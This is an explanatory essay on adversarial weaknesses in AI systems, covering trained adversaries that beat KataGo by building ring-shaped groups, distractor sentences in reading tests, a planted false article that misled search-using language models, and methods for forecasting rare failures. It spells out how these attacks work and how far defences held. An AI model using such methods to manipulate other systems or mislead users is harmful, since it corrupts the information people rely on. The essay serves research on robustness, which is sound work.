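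In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two stones from KataGo and beat it by two games to one, whereas a weaker player who knew about the rings could give KataGo nine stones. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits Shin's strategy of avoiding fights and securing territory.

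Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and such a player would normally have no chance against either program. People have also beaten both programs and several others by playing the ring strategy themselves. Adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers too, but a person cannot look at the perturbation in an image, understand why it works and reproduce it by hand.

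### Why the rings are hard for KataGo

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about later research on these attacks. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. They also vary enormously, including in size, the state of the stones inside them and the number of empty points each group touches. Lessons from other large groups apparently do not carry over well enough to rings.

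KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups is better evidence of a missing concept than the misclassified panda. The rule for capturing stones fits in one sentence and is the same for every shape, including rings, whereas no rule that simple identifies a panda in a picture. KataGo evaluates most groups extremely well, so it seems to have learned something that gives the correct evaluation for common shapes.

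With extra time, people correct most of the errors they make on briefly shown pictures, but extra time does not remove KataGo's losses in the same way. A search that examined every continuation would find the right move, but a person recognises the danger without examining millions of positions.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

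Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to be one of the easier domains for building a robust system. On average, KataGo plays far better than people, and an opponent has few legal moves to choose from. Ordinary strength and robustness also need not conflict in Go, because a perfect player would do at least as well against a strange opponent as against another perfect player. Go differs in this respect from the task that Tsipras and colleagues built to show such a conflict.

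They tested KataGo's own defence, which by then included more ring positions, and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

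| Defended program | Program's visits | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% ("gift" attack) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every attack except the "gift" attack captured rings. The rings differed in size and in what was inside them, but people found them about equally easy to handle. The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents with its own habits may never have to correct a mistake they share.

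In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the rule. He suspects the network overgeneralised from ordinary games, where the rule hardly ever matters and similar shapes are harmless. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring mistakes.

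The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent, but its win rate fell to 4% when the opponent had 4,096 visits. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had been trained on. Many defences for image classifiers had similarly looked strong until someone designed an attack for them.

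*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a later, promising result. Mixing convolutional and transformer layers in one network lowered the ring attack's measured success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the measurement used 24 published games by the original adversary, not an adversary trained against the new network, and Tseng and colleagues had shown that this difference can matter a lot.

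### Distracting sentences in a reading test

Language models bring back some of the disputes that Go avoids, because changing a sentence can change its meaning. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used a benchmark in which a program reads a paragraph and answers a question about it. To avoid the problem of changed meaning, Jia and Liang added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled an answer but left the correct answer unchanged.

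One question was which quarterback was 38 at a particular Super Bowl, and the accompanying paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a program answered "Jeff Dean". With sentences like this added, the average score of sixteen published programs fell from 75% to 36%, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. People's scores fell by only about 13 points.

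These programs missed differences that people consider decisive, such as the name of the game, whereas image classifiers change their answers because of differences that people consider irrelevant. Both failures suggest that high scores came partly from cues that usually accompany the right answer. Here, the cue was probably a sentence that shared many words with the question.

Bowman (2021), in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, pointed out that researchers kept citing this result as evidence about current language technology, although newer systems did much better on the same test. He warned that selecting failures from weak or outdated systems can lead readers to underrate the best ones, and he worried that this would leave people unprepared for the harm that capable systems might do. Test sets made up of questions that one model got wrong have a similar problem. That model's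 low score on them is guaranteed, so it doesn't measure how often the model errs in ordinary use.

### One false article at the top of the search results

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested a more recent version of the same weakness. A language model that searches the web has to choose which sources to rely on, and on the real web it is hard to tell whether its answer came from the pages it found or from its training. They therefore had GPT-5 write four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some reliable and some not. They removed the questions GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587.

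Each model could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half of the trials, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results. All the true articles remained available, and the researchers instructed the models to be sceptical and compare sources.

| Who answered | Correct without the false article | Correct with it | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
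| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% | 5% |

One question was about the maximum fine under a fictional law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, called the correct figure a common mistake and cited an invented study. GPT-4o read only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

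The models hardly searched more when their sources disagreed. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools an average of 6.45 times per question without the false article and 6.61 times with it. Extra searching did not always help. In one case, GPT-5 used the tools 162 times to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

Nobody searched for the article most likely to fool a particular model, so this is not a worst-case test in the sense used for images. The researchers also knew the right answers, because they had invented the worlds. The large drop is therefore good evidence that these models, with these simple instructions, gave too much weight to a prominent source.

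The comparison with people is less secure. It covers 50 questions from one of the four worlds, and 93% of 50 is not a whole number of correct answers. The researchers present the comparison only as a check that the questions were answerable. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost everything wrong even without the false article, so the test may have suited some models badly for reasons unrelated to misinformation. Bowman's warning also applies, since newer models have replaced all of those tested. Many products also add instructions or checks that the experiment left out.

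### When a test made for people is valid for a model

Developers often test language models on exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked when a good result on such an exam shows that a model understands the subject. Their title refers to the same sham villages that Goodfellow and colleagues had compared image classifiers to.

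An exam can work with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues write an interpretation of a concept as a function f that says whether each possible example is valid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is as small as possible and

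$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

No person can answer all the questions in S correctly while misunderstanding the concept. This may not hold for a model whose possible misunderstandings are not in F_h. Such a model could pass the exam and then make mistakes that no person who passed would make, which the researchers call potemkins.

This explains precisely why a short test is better evidence about a person than about a machine. Inferring understanding from a model's exam score requires an assumption about how the model can go wrong.

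The researchers looked for potemkins by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misclassified about 27% of the examples they were shown, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. (The paper reports this error rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

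In a second experiment, models wrote questions about a concept, answered them, sometimes deliberately incorrectly, and then graded the answers. In about 31% of cases, the grade conflicted with whether the model had intended the answer to be correct. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, since a model may also mark its own mistakes as correct.

The formal argument is sound, but the experiments do not test its claim about people. The researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one, which suggests that a definition is not a keystone for people either. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring several correct classifications before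 crediting a model with the concept, and the model's later answers improved only modestly.

The models are also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so their failure rates should not be read as estimates for current models. Even within the study, models trained to reason before answering contradicted themselves less often than the others when they judged examples they had just written. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. We still need to ask whether a model's misunderstandings resemble ours whenever we test it with a human exam.

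### Whether more reasoning makes models robust

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and they can do this for more or less time, much as KataGo can search more or less before it moves. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier research in which Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models more resistant to many text-based attacks.

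Longer reasoning helped much less with adversarial images. One set of pictures altered to fool Google's Bard also fooled OpenAI's o1 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time with the longest reasoning tested.

McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps more when a model's training has prepared it for the kind of material in the attack. They gave the vision component of one model some adversarial training, and extra reasoning then made the whole model considerably more robust than before. When reasoning about a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the adversarially trained version mentioned the snout 28 times. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

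KataGo's results fit this idea fairly well. Search corrected the shallow "gift" mistake more easily than the ring mistakes, where the network misjudges many of the positions that the search examines. In the synthetic web experiment, the models had all the evidence they needed but mostly did not use the extra time available. More reasoning time therefore protects a system only if it detects that something is wrong and can identify the correct evidence.

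### What carries over from image classifiers

Like image classifiers, Go programs and language models can perform very well on average and still fail in ways that a person would easily avoid. The Go result is the strongest example because KataGo is far better at Go than any person. Its failure cannot be explained by general weakness at the game or by disagreement over labels.

The explanations for adversarial images apply less well to Go. In an image, thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but an opponent in Go places one stone at a time. There is also no evidence that KataGo relies on a real but fragile pattern that people cannot see. It seems to have lacked experience with rings, a gap that more examples partly filled, whereas more photographs would not be expected to remove a non-robust feature.

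The failures in language are also easier to understand, because a sentence about Jeff Dean or a confident article about an $8.7 million fine might mislead a careless reader too. They are more relevant to ordinary use than failures caused by invisible perturbations, because web pages contain misleading text whether or not anyone is attacking a model.

### Estimating rare failures across many uses

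A planted article or a trained opponent shows that a failure is possible, but a company also needs to know how often it will happen. This is difficult for language models because so many people use them. A perfect score on 10,000 tests cannot rule out an error rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 errors in a billion uses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from a much smaller test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each query x has some probability p(x) of producing a particular failure. Even if no failure occurs in the test, some queries come closer to producing one than others. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities among n queries grows in a regular way, roughly as

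$$\log\frac{1}{p_{\max}(n)}\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they fit to the test results. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing the failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^6 chance. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of a million queries would have an exponent of about 2.5, or roughly a 1 in 340 chance of producing the failure. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would probably not have seen it.

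Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. These forecasts estimate how bad the worst of many ordinary uses will be, which neither average scores nor selected failures show. But the method assumes that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without learning to handle the rings, and a forecast based on those games would have been of little use for predicting how it would do against an opponent that set out to build them.
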